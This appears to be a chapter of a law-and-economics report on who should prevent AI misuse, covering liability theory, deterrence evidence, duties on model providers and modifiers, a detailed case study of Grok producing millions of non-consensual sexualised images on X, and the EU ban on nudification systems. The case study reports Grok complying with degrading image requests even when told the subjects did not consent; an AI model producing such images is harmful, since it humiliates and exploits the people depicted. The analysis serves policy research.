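Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) add in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* that the chosen party must be able to act on its conclusions as well as reach them. The screening firm may understand the danger of an unfair ranking better than its supplier, but it can't retrain the model.

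The principle doesn't depend on blame. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses it to argue that carmakers should bear the cost of crashes. According to the article, drivers and courts now have to weigh costs and benefits they aren't equipped to judge, while manufacturers are best placed to reduce the costs and insure against them.

Taken literally, though, the principle seems to favour penalties on users, because the man who orders the gravestone cards could prevent all the harm at no cost by stopping. The law often can't make him stop, and the economic case for a provider duty depends on this. If the law could reliably stop him at low cost, a filter that also inconvenienced thousands of honest customers would waste money.

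### A filter for 1,000 firms

Suppose 1,000 firms build products on one model, and misuse of those products causes €10 million of harm a year. A good filter would prevent 80 per cent of it, or €8 million. Each firm could build its own for €50,000 a year, which would cost €50 million in total. Alternatively, the provider could build one for €2 million and each firm could spend €1,000 connecting it, for a total of €3 million.

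The shared filter saves €47 million and, more importantly, makes filtering worth its cost. Separate filters would cost €50 million to prevent €8 million of harm, so a regulator that ordered every firm to build its own would cost society more than the abuse does. The shared filter costs €3 million, which leaves society €5 million better off. The saving comes from doing the same work once, so it depends on the number of firms. With 40 firms, separate filters would cost €2 million and the shared one €2.04 million. The shared filter is cheaper from 41 firms upwards.

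The result can reverse when the harm depends on local context. Suppose the problem is now that hiring tools reject people for lacking qualifications the job doesn't need, such as a forklift licence for someone who will only pack boxes. Each firm already talks to the employers that use its tool and can check its rankings for €4,000. The provider would first have to learn about each product and its customers, which might cost €20,000 per firm.

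| Harm | Firms act separately | Provider does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every product | 1,000 × €50,000 = €50 million | €2 million + 1,000 × €1,000 = €3 million |
| Different in every product | 1,000 × €4,000 = €4 million | 1,000 × €20,000 = €20 million |

Even in the second case, the provider may be able to help. If it spent €1 million on a testing kit that halved each firm's cost to €2,000, the total cost would fall from €4 million to €3 million. The firms would still decide what counts as a fair ranking, but they wouldn't each have to write software to compare hundreds of CVs.

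These prices are invented, and no public data show what connecting a filter or checking a ranking costs across a large group of firms. But the example does show that before choosing a rule, a regulator should find out how many firms would otherwise duplicate the work and how much each would have to tell the provider before the provider could do it for them.

### When both parties can take precautions

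The least-cost avoider principle works best when one party can prevent the harm alone. It suits a shared filter less well, because the filter prevents nothing until the firms connect it.

| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €10 million | €10 million |
| Only the provider | €2 million | €10 million | €12 million |
| The provider and all the firms | €3 million | €2 million | €5 million |

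Placing a duty only on the provider could leave everyone worse off than having no duty, while placing one only on the firms that use the model would force them to build their own filters or ignore the law.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the standard analysis of such problems. It separates two decisions: how carefully people do something, and how much of it they do. A driver can obey every traffic rule and still endanger pedestrians by driving more miles. Write *x* for the injurer's care, *y* for the amount of activity, *a*(*x*, *y*) for what the activity is worth to the injurer after paying for care, and *l*(*x*) for the expected loss to victims per unit of activity. When only the injurer can affect the risk, society gains

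*W* = *a*(*x*, *y*) − *y* × *l*(*x*).

Under strict liability, injurers pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were. They therefore weigh that harm against their own gains and choose the levels of care and activity that are best for society. Under a negligence rule, injurers pay only if they took less care than the law requires. They therefore take the required care, but ignore the remaining harm when deciding how much of the activity to do. Suppose a provider has taken due care, and a million further requests would earn it €100 but cause €300 of harm. It would sell them under a negligence rule but not under strict liability, where it would have to pay the €300.

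Shavell proves that when victims can also reduce the risk, no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both sides to choose the right levels of care and activity. Each side will limit its activity properly only if it bears the whole loss. But if the injurer pays the victim €100 for a €100 loss, the victim has no reason to cut back, and if the injurer pays nothing, the injurer has no reason to. Under a negligence rule, both sides at least take proper care, injurers to avoid liability and victims because they bear any remaining loss.

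Shavell notes that adding another instrument, such as a tax on the injurer's activity, can solve the problem. This is a good argument for combining compensation with regulation. Unlike damages, a tax or fine paid to the state doesn't reduce the victim's loss, so it can give the provider a reason to act without making the victim careless.

The victims in Shavell's analysis are pedestrians or customers, who can take precautions, whereas a rejected job applicant can hardly guard against software they have never seen. The provider and the screening firm can act, and both contribute to the harm. The lesson about care still applies to them. If each has a clear standard to meet, neither can excuse its failure by blaming the other. The provider would have to supply a working filter and its error rates, and the firm would have to connect the filter and test it on real CVs.

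Shavell's model also gives an economic reason for documentation. In his example, diners know how risky restaurants are on average but can't tell which kitchens are clean. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so none spends enough. If diners knew the risk at each restaurant, the careless ones would lose customers even without liability. Published failure rates could put similar pressure on AI providers, because the screening firm could pay more for a safer model. But this pressure protects only customers who bear the loss themselves. A firm that bears none of the loss from unfair rankings may prefer the cheaper model even when it knows the risk.

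Shavell also distinguishes goods that people use up from goods that they keep. If the seller of a lawnmower will compensate its owner for any accident, the owner has no reason to mow less often. A rented model is like a good that people use up, since the customer pays for each use and the price can include the expected harm. A downloaded model is more like the lawnmower. Its developer can't charge for each use, so the person running it should probably bear more of the cost of any harm.

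### What a fine is worth to a user

Shavell's parties cause harm by accident, while the man with the gravestone cards intends it. The simplest economic model of deterrence assumes that such a person compares the gain with the expected punishment, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. He goes ahead if

gain > probability × penalty + effort.

Suppose misusing an app is worth €20 to a user, and he has a 0.1 per cent chance of a €10,000 fine. The expected fine is 0.001 × €10,000 = €10, so he still gains €10. Now suppose that safeguards force him to reword his request, open another account and find another payment card, and that he would pay €15 to avoid this trouble. His total cost rises to €25, which is more than the misuse is worth to him, so he gives up.

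The safeguards alone wouldn't stop him, because €15 is less than €20, and neither would the fine alone. Their effects add up, so a lawmaker who asks only which one works better may reject a combination that would stop him. Without safeguards, the law would need a fine above €20,000 or a chance of punishment above 0.2 per cent to stop him.

The economic model treats a crime like a purchase, so the penalty only has to exceed the offender's gain. Calabresi and Melamed explain why the law usually requires more. If a thief had to pay only the value of the stolen goods, anyone could take anything at a price set by a court. Few people would accept that a man may terrorise his former partner as long as he values doing so at more than the fine. Punishment also expresses condemnation, which a filter cannot do.

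Raising the probability is usually a better investment than raising the fine. In a review of research on crime, the criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of what follows. Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment as convincing:

- In a randomised trial, the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, made people much more likely to pay overdue court fines.
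- Under California's "three strikes" law, people facing 25 years or more for their next serious conviction had about 20 per cent fewer arrests than a comparable group. The cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
- Offending in Florida didn't fall measurably at 18, when punishments become much harsher.
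- In a national survey, young men thought jail for car theft more likely once they counted as adults, by 5.2 percentage points on average, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

Lengthening an already long prison sentence therefore seems to deter little crime, though a short sentence can deter a lot if it is nearly certain. Drawing on Nagin's earlier work, the US National Institute of Justice says more bluntly that even draconian punishment is an ineffective deterrent if criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. The simple formula does not account for this, because it treats a 0.1 per cent chance of a €10,000 fine and a 10 per cent chance of a €100 fine as equal.

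Nagin's point concerns being caught in particular, because punishment comes at the end of several steps. If investigators identify 2 per cent of abusers, prosecutors charge 25 per cent of those, courts convict 40 per cent of the people charged, and half of those convicted get a fine, the overall probability is

0.02 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Doubling any of the four rates would change the formula's result equally, but almost all the evidence that certainty deters people concerns the first. One likely reason is that people lose the respect of friends and family when they are arrested, whatever a court later decides. This evidence favours provider duties that help identify abusers over a law that doubles the fine. Such duties include keeping logs, passing on user identifiers and answering the police quickly.

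### Anonymous, foreign and penniless offenders

Online misuse tends to weaken each part of this calculation. An anonymous user avoids both the fine and the disapproval of people they know. If an abuser lives abroad, the police need help from another country, which may have more urgent cases or may not treat the conduct as a crime. Someone with only €500 can't pay a €10,000 fine, so a 0.1 per cent chance of having to pay has an expected cost of at most 50 cents. Prison can punish people without money, but it is expensive and only works on those the police can find.

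Increased enforcement also deters only people who notice it. *Arrested Development*, a paper on how people judge the risk of arrest, reports that several earlier studies looked for a link between the actual and perceived risk of punishment and found none. A user may never hear that prosecutions have doubled, but they notice immediately when an app rejects their request.

Nagin's research on policing gives this some support. Police can catch offenders after a crime or discourage it beforehand by being present, and Nagin thinks that presence accounts for most of their deterrent effect. When the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud was less affected. In a randomised trial in Minneapolis, doubling patrols at high-crime places cut calls to the police about crime by 6 to 13 per cent.

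Like a patrol, a filter acts before the harm occurs and in the place where it would occur. But the Danish example also gives reason for caution, because making an abusive picture at home is probably more like fraud than street robbery. A filter that blocks one request in ten, with no further consequences, may encourage a determined user to try again.

Besides being usable against people who run downloaded models, penalties still have one large advantage over safeguards, which is that they place the burden on wrongdoers. Fining the man with the gravestone cards costs the app's other 20,000 customers nothing beyond their taxes.

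### Objections to provider duties

Provider duties can fail because the provider doesn't know enough about how people use its model. Teichmann accepts that providers can foresee general dangers, such as disinformation or help with writing malware, but points out that the deployer controls who uses the system, for what tasks and with what human checks. A sensible duty would therefore make the provider responsible for faults that recur across products. Otherwise, it would require the provider to supply tools and information rather than make decisions about individual uses.

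Downstream firms may also do less to prevent harm once providers are responsible for it. Suppose a firm's own checks catch 60 per cent of harmful requests and the provider's new filter catches 70 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 1 − (0.4 × 0.3) = 88 per cent. If the firm then drops its own checks to save money, the figure falls to 70 per cent, and most of the filter's benefit is lost. This risk is realistic, since half of Gao and colleagues' interviewees already left ethics and robustness to the companies behind their models. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by keeping the firm liable for its product, as EU law does, and by requiring providers to publish what their filters miss.

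Blocking lawful use is a more serious cost because the provider does not pay for it. Williams and colleagues describe a "misuse-use trade-off", in which restrictions that make a model harder to misuse can also prevent valuable uses. If the shared filter cost each of the 1,000 firms €5,000 a year in lost business, the losses would cancel out the entire €5 million benefit. A provider that faces fines for harm but pays nothing for wrongly blocked requests will tend to restrict too much.

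In the classifier example, the lower threshold produced about 45 extra false alarms for each extra harmful message caught. If a wrongly blocked message costs its sender €2, that threshold is worthwhile only when the harmful message would have caused more than about €90 of damage. A law should therefore name the harms that justify frequent false alarms instead of imposing a blanket duty to "block harmful content".

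Fixed costs also favour large companies. A €2 million filter costs 0.02 per cent of turnover for a provider with sales of €10 billion, but 20 per cent for one with sales of €10 million. Free classifiers reduce this gap, and lawmakers could let small providers share a filter or exempt them from the most expensive duties. But abusers can use a small provider's model too, so it would be safer to base exemptions on how much damage a model can do than on what its provider can afford.

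If abusers move to another model, the duty only changes where the harm happens. Nagin reports that extra patrols in high-crime areas didn't push much crime into neighbouring streets, and that some of those streets became safer. This is encouraging but only weakly relevant, because opening another website takes less effort than moving to another street. But some abusers will give up, especially those who act on impulse or don't know where else to go. The shared filter costs €3 million and prevents €8 million of harm if nobody moves, so it remains worthwhile as long as less than five-eighths of that harm reappears elsewhere. A regulator could estimate this share by checking how much abuse rises on other services when one provider tightens its rules.

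### Regulating the firms that modify models

Someone still has to deal with firms that remove or weaken a provider's safeguards, and Williams and colleagues compare three ways of doing so. Their analysis covers "downstream developers", meaning anyone who modifies another company's model by retraining it or building software around it. It excludes firms that use a model as it is.

Such changes can greatly improve a model at little cost. In research that Williams and colleagues cite, most of the techniques studied improved a finished model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many improved it as much as a twentyfold increase. Retraining typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. This is another reason to doubt that the amount of computation a change uses is a good test of whether it matters.

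| Approach | What it might require | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | Register, test the changed model, restore weakened safeguards, report incidents | The regulator can act directly against a dangerous change | It covers a huge and varied group, many of whom can't see inside the original model |
| Regulate upstream developers | Check customers before letting them retrain a model, monitor retraining, limit risky changes, leave a safety margin | Fewer and better-resourced companies have to comply | They can't predict every change, and many controls are impractical for downloadable models |
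| Issue guidance or clarify liability law | Voluntary good practice, or compensation after harm occurs | It keeps regulation narrow, and liability applies only to harm that has happened | Firms may ignore guidance, and victims may struggle to prove fault |

Upstream duties could go well beyond documentation. A provider might have to refuse customers who have broken the rules, or cut off anyone who retrains a model on material about chemical weapons. Such duties could make harmful changes harder, but providers would also have to inspect customers' data and perhaps store their conversations for long periods. If the rules covered only the main company, it could avoid them by setting up a subsidiary to do the retraining.

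Regulating downstream developers directly is also costly. Small firms find compliance hardest, and some might leave the market or ignore the rules and hope that nobody checks. A regulator would need far more staff to supervise thousands of firms than a few dozen model providers. The objection about fixed costs therefore applies to both approaches, and may apply more strongly to regulating downstream developers.

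Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for upstream and downstream developers, but expect that binding rules on upstream developers will be necessary. These rules would require upstream developers to consider how customers might change their models, work out which changes create unacceptable risks, and add safeguards where feasible. Meanwhile, they recommend that governments investigate whether modified models are causing harm. If modified models cause harm despite these measures, they recommend placing duties on a small group of downstream developers too.

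The proposed test for that group has three parts:

1. Is the original model already subject to regulation? If it isn't, the downstream developer has no new duties.
2. Did the developer knowingly or intentionally alter the model's safeguards in a significant way? If so, it is covered.
3. If not, does it have some other reason to believe that its changes could create unacceptable risks? A warning from the upstream developer might be one. If so, it is also covered.

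A developer that meets the test would have to register with the authorities, explain what it changed and why, and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had brought the risk under control.

The screening firm would almost certainly escape these duties if it retrained a model on ordinary CVs, but a company that sold an "uncensored" version of a model with its refusals removed would not. This matches the least-cost avoider principle fairly well, because the second company can prevent the harm by leaving the safeguards alone. The test is less suited to accidental damage. A firm that unknowingly weakens a safeguard might meet neither criterion, and the test's third part could even reward a firm for not checking. Requiring a short, standard safety check after any substantial retraining would solve most of this problem, and the upstream developer could supply the check.

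Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they found few verifiable cases in which a downstream modification caused harm, partly because reports of misuse rarely establish whether anyone had changed the model. Their case for upstream rules therefore rests mainly on who has the resources and access to act, and they don't estimate how much harm such rules would prevent.

Penalties should work better against companies that remove safeguards than against individual users. A company that sells a modified model has to advertise it, take payments and keep its customers, so investigators have more ways to find the company. A 20 per cent chance of a €100,000 fine has an expected cost of €20,000, which could easily exceed the profit from a small app. Somebody who uploads the same model anonymously and charges nothing is much harder to punish.

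## Sexual deepfakes: safeguards in the model compared with penalties for users

Most of the prices and probabilities in the economic argument are invented, because providers rarely publish how much abuse a safeguard stops. The closest thing to a real test came in December 2025 and January 2026, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, let anyone alter photographs of people to show them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. Grok posted millions of these pictures before xAI restricted it, and researchers measured its output before and after the restriction.

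xAI also owns the social network X, where Grok has an account. A man could reply to a woman's photograph with a request to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture under her own post. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that 95 per cent of the posts addressed to Grok were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post. Users didn't have to trick a filter, because plain requests worked.

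### The surge and the restrictions

Conger, Freedman and Thompson counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before 31 December (*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times, 2026). On that day, Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the following nine days, about 14 times as many. The table draws mainly on the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

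| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI introduces a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website |
| December 2025 | Requests to undress people on X increase throughout the month |
| 31 December | Musk posts the bikini picture |
| 2 January 2026 | French authorities open an investigation |
| 3 January | Musk warns that users who make illegal content will face consequences |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok until the end of 2026 |
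| 9 January | X limits image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | The UK regulator Ofcom opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation; X announces technical restrictions |
| 26 January | The European Commission announces an investigation of X |

Conger and colleagues date the limit to 8 January, probably because it was still the 8th in America. The restrictions of 14 January stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and DW reported that they applied to paying users too. According to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, xAI also promised to block content in places where it was illegal.

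Some governments pressured both the company and its users. India's technology ministry told X to remove unlawful images and punish the people who had asked for them, and ordered a review of Grok's technology and governance, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

### Counting the images

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over a large set of Grok's posts, one to detect women and one to classify the pictures as sexual or not, and then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample and extrapolated from it. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini to classify a sample and checked 100 images by hand.

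| Who counted | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual pose, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid | 65% | 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% | None given |

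The shares differ partly because the definitions differ. None of the definitions depends on consent, so the totals may include pictures people ordered of themselves.

Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a separate count by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, who found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January. That is about 161,000 images a day, similar to the New York Times estimate, which comes to about 200,000. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives 6,700 for the whole day, but the hourly figure fits the other evidence much better.

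The estimate for images of children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Anyone judging age from a picture will also mistake some adults for children and some children for adults.

### Why the share fell

AI Forensics found that the share of sampled images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from 53 per cent to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. It gives no sample size for those dates, but even 20 randomly chosen images would make chance a very unlikely explanation. The fall is therefore probably real, though its cause is much harder to establish.

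AI Forensics interprets the fall as a sign that X had installed some safeguards. If so, X had at least partly switched them on before announcing them, because the measurement ended on the day of the announcement. But the fall could have other causes. X had put image generation behind a paywall a few days before the announcement, regulators in several countries were investigating, victims were complaining publicly, and some users may have lost interest.

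The paywall must have greatly reduced the number of images. Before it, verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, accounted for 22 per cent of them. If these users had carried on as before and everyone else had stopped, there would have been 22 images after the paywall for every 100 before it. With the share in minimal attire still at 53 per cent, the number of such images would have fallen from 53 to about 12. With the share at 10 per cent, it would have fallen to about two. On these assumptions, the paywall accounted for most of the fall in these images, and whatever lowered the share removed most of the rest.

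The paywall might even explain the lower share, if paying users had always asked for different pictures. If 10 per cent of their images showed people in minimal attire, and 65 per cent of everyone else's did, the overall share before the paywall would have been

0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 65% ≈ 53%,

which is what Bouchaud measured. Removing the non-paying users would then cut the share to 10 per cent without any safeguard in the model. A gap that wide between the two groups seems unlikely. AI Forensics evidently recorded which users were verified, so it could settle the question by publishing the share for each group in its first sample.

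A paying user has also given X a card number and is easier to trace. If that made some subscribers more careful, part of the paywall's effect came from the fear of punishment. Threats alone seem to have done little. Musk warned users on 3 January, and Oh was still counting thousands of sexualised images an hour the following week, though there might have been more without the warning.

### The same requests to four chatbots

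The share of sexual pictures among Grok's posts depends on what people ask for as well as on what Grok refuses. Sending Grok a fixed set of requests removes the effect of user demand. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports the results of such a test, which nine Reuters reporters ran after the restrictions. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions.

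Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, or 82 per cent. In 31 of those cases the reporter had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 that the picture would be used to degrade them. On 27 and 28 January it complied with 29 of 43, or 67 per cent. Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything in between. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

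The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. This is better evidence for safeguards than the fall on X, because the people asking, the photographs and the criminal law were the same for all four chatbots, and the difference was in the providers' choices. The test doesn't show how the chatbots would respond to determined abusers, because the reporters made simple requests. In a later test of sexualised celebrity images, Gemini rejected one request but eventually produced another picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

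Grok's public account became more restrictive. Conger and colleagues found that it now mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't extend to Grok's own website and app, where users could make far more explicit pictures in private. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Unless we know how the researchers obtained the conversations, we can't treat that as a rate for all users. Desmarais, in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, dates the analysis to 19 January and reports that Grok refused a sexual request from Euronews the next day.

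The protection also seems to have depended on whether the person pictured was a man or a woman. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test in which a reporter for The Verge uploaded photographs of himself. Grok removed his clothes in the images for free, and its website didn't require an account.

### One company in control

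xAI was both the model provider and the deployer. It trained the model, ran the account and owned the social network that displayed the pictures, so it could restrict all three without asking a customer to install anything. The episode therefore tests protection that a provider builds into its own service. It says much less about classifiers or documentation that a provider hands to other companies.

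If the greeting-card company had rented its image model from xAI, restricting Grok's X account would not have affected the card app, just as it did not affect Grok's own website. xAI would have had to change the model itself, filter requests from all its customers, or send each customer a tool and rely on them to use it. The last option would almost certainly have taken longer than the five days between the paywall and the announcement of 14 January.

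xAI seems to have had few people responsible for preventing this kind of harm. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Rival chatbots' refusals suggest that the abuse was preventable, though the team's size doesn't prove that more staff would have prevented it.

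xAI had also accepted a relevant duty on paper. It signed the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the risks to identify. In January 2026, though, the Commission couldn't yet fine a model provider under the AI Act. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already required X to assess the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and the Commission's investigation was still open in early December.

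### What users and platforms risk

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and three if the person is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

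A 48-hour limit is useful to a victim who has found the picture, but at Oh's rate, Grok would have posted about 320,000 more sexualised images in that time. Many of them wouldn't have qualified for removal, because the Act covers only nudity and explicit sexual conduct. A picture that puts a woman in an ordinary bikini generally falls outside it, however humiliating she finds it. X's own rule of 14 January was stricter than the law in that it covered bikinis.

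Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that the first sentence under the Act, in September 2026, was a 15-year term for crimes that involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. Because the maximum sentences for publishing an image are so low, the other crimes probably account for much of the term. The following month, the first person sentenced under Australia's federal deepfake law avoided jail, although he had made and distributed explicit images of a teenage girl, according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026).

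In England and Wales, sharing an intimate image without consent has been a crime since January 2024, even if the image is fake. Since early 2026, it has also been an offence to create such an image of an adult or ask for one, even if the offender never shares it. English law also treats a picture as intimate if only underwear covers the person's private parts, so it could apply to some images that American law misses. These offences punish users, but in January 2026 the government promised to ban the supply of nudification tools, meaning software designed to undress people in photographs, through its Crime and Policing Bill.

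Platforms in Britain also have duties. In September, Ofcom (2026) told companies they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Its investigation of X has moved slowly. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom was still raising serious concerns with the company in October, mainly about hate and terrorist material. Ofcom doesn't appear to have announced a decision on Grok.

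Penalties on users would be hard to enforce in the Grok case because so many people requested sexualised images. It should otherwise have been an easy case, since the requests were public and showed the requester's account name, with the victim's photograph directly above. If each requester asked for ten, the New York Times estimate of 1.8 million images would mean 180,000 requesters, and prosecuting just 1 per cent of them would take 1,800 cases across many countries. Ten is a guess, but the courts would struggle even if the figure were a hundred.

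Two convictions can't show whether the new offences deter anyone. The likelihood of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment, so it would be more useful to know how many victims complain, how many suspects the police identify, and how quickly. Comparing those figures with the number of new images, before and after an offence took effect, would come closer to measuring deterrence than counting convictions. The English offence of creating sexual deepfakes could be studied this way, because it took effect on a single date and didn't apply in most other countries where people used the same tools.

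### Moving to another tool

A user whom Grok refuses can go to a website made for undressing people in photographs. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited sites of this kind were still reachable from Germany and Italy on 2 December. Together the sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. In a test that used an AI-generated photograph, none of ten sites rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

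At least two of the sites send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the label is accurate, Alibaba can't cut off their access, but other companies can refuse them service. Mantzarlis found that the sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google to operate, and that Meta was running ads for the platform behind one of them.

These figures show that alternatives exist, but not that Grok's users moved to them. A better test would compare daily visits to the sites just before and after 9 and 14 January. It would also need to include use of Grok's own website and app, the easiest place for a blocked X user to go.

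There is some reason to think many users didn't move. Sites for making sexual deepfakes existed long before the surge, yet none had produced anything on this scale. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for such material, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough because videos take more work than pictures. Still, a large share of Grok's requests probably came from people who would never have looked for a specialist site, and who made the pictures because it took one public reply and was free. A refusal by the model may well be enough to stop those people.

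### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material. The Commission's original proposal to amend the Act contained neither ban. According to Cuatrecasas, the Council and Parliament added them in March, two months after the Grok episode.

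The conditions for providers and deployers differ, according to the text quoted by Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A provider breaks the law in either of two situations:

- Producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

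A deployer breaks the law only if it uses the system in order to make such material. An advertising agency doesn't break the law if its image tool unexpectedly produces a nude picture of a client, even if the tool's provider should have installed a filter. People acting privately don't count as deployers, so the ban mainly binds providers and leaves penalties for users to the member states.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, including when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. Refusals by competing chatbots would be good evidence of the state of the art. A provider that intends its system for lawful, consensual images must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Mantzarlis found nudification sites where users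 only tick a box to say that the person agreed, which seems unlikely to meet that standard.

The ban would not have covered many of the images researchers counted in January. It applies to realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the recitals exclude partly nude pictures that show neither. Most ordinary bikini pictures therefore remain lawful under Article 5, as do most of the images Reuters requested. The ban more clearly covers the nudity and sexual acts that users could produce on Grok's own website. Lawmakers had a reason to draw the line there, since a wider ban might have applied to clothes shops whose customers try on swimwear virtually, but this leaves the most common form of the abuse to other laws and providers' own rules.

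A court can also block a badly written ban. In July xAI sued to block Minnesota's law against nudification technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps but argues that the law is so broad that it violates the constitutional protection of speech. The EU's ban is narrower because it includes conditions on foreseeability and safeguards, but those conditions leave more room for dispute about what a provider should have done.

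Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, but the AI Office alone supervises systems that run on the same company's model or form part of a very large online platform. Grok on X meets both conditions. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* says that individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

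The Commission has started to address sites with no office in Europe by questioning the companies that help people find them. On the first day of the ban, it used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. It is also consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are the best approach while the Commission has yet to enforce the old ones against X. That criticism is fair, although the older law regulates platforms and did not cover Grok's separate website and app in January.

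The ban also applies to companies that rent their models. If the greeting-card app let customers turn an uploaded photograph into a realistic nude, its four-person maker would be the provider of the system and would need adequate safeguards. With a turnover of €2 million, it would risk a fine of up to €140,000. The ban covers AI systems, so it appears not to apply to a supplier that sells only the model. The card company's cheapest protection is to choose a model that already refuses such requests and to test those refusals before launch with AI-generated portraits of people who don't exist.

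## Evidence from chemicals, medicines and online piracy

The Grok episode lasted a few weeks and involved one company. Governments have spent decades trying to change how people use chemicals, medicines and copied music, usually with much less control. Researchers have measured some of the results.

### Safety data sheets for chemicals

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, requires suppliers to give business customers a safety data sheet for each hazardous product, describing its dangers and how to handle, store and dispose of it. For hazardous substances that a company registers in quantities of at least ten tonnes a year, suppliers must also attach exposure scenarios, which set out safe conditions for particular uses. A scenario might specify the ventilation a workshop needs when staff spray a solvent. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a chapter in a model's documentation on how to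 use the model safely to rank job applicants, which Annex XII of the AI Act doesn't require.

Suppliers nearly always provide safety data sheets, but many of the sheets are faulty. In 2023, inspectors in 28 European countries checked more than 2,500 of them. Textination's *ECHA* (2024), a reprint of the European Chemicals Agency's announcement, reports that suppliers had provided a sheet in 96 per cent of the cases that required one, but 35 per cent of the sheets broke the rules. About 27 per cent had poor data, such as wrong information about hazards or ingredients, and 18 per cent lacked exposure scenarios that the law required.

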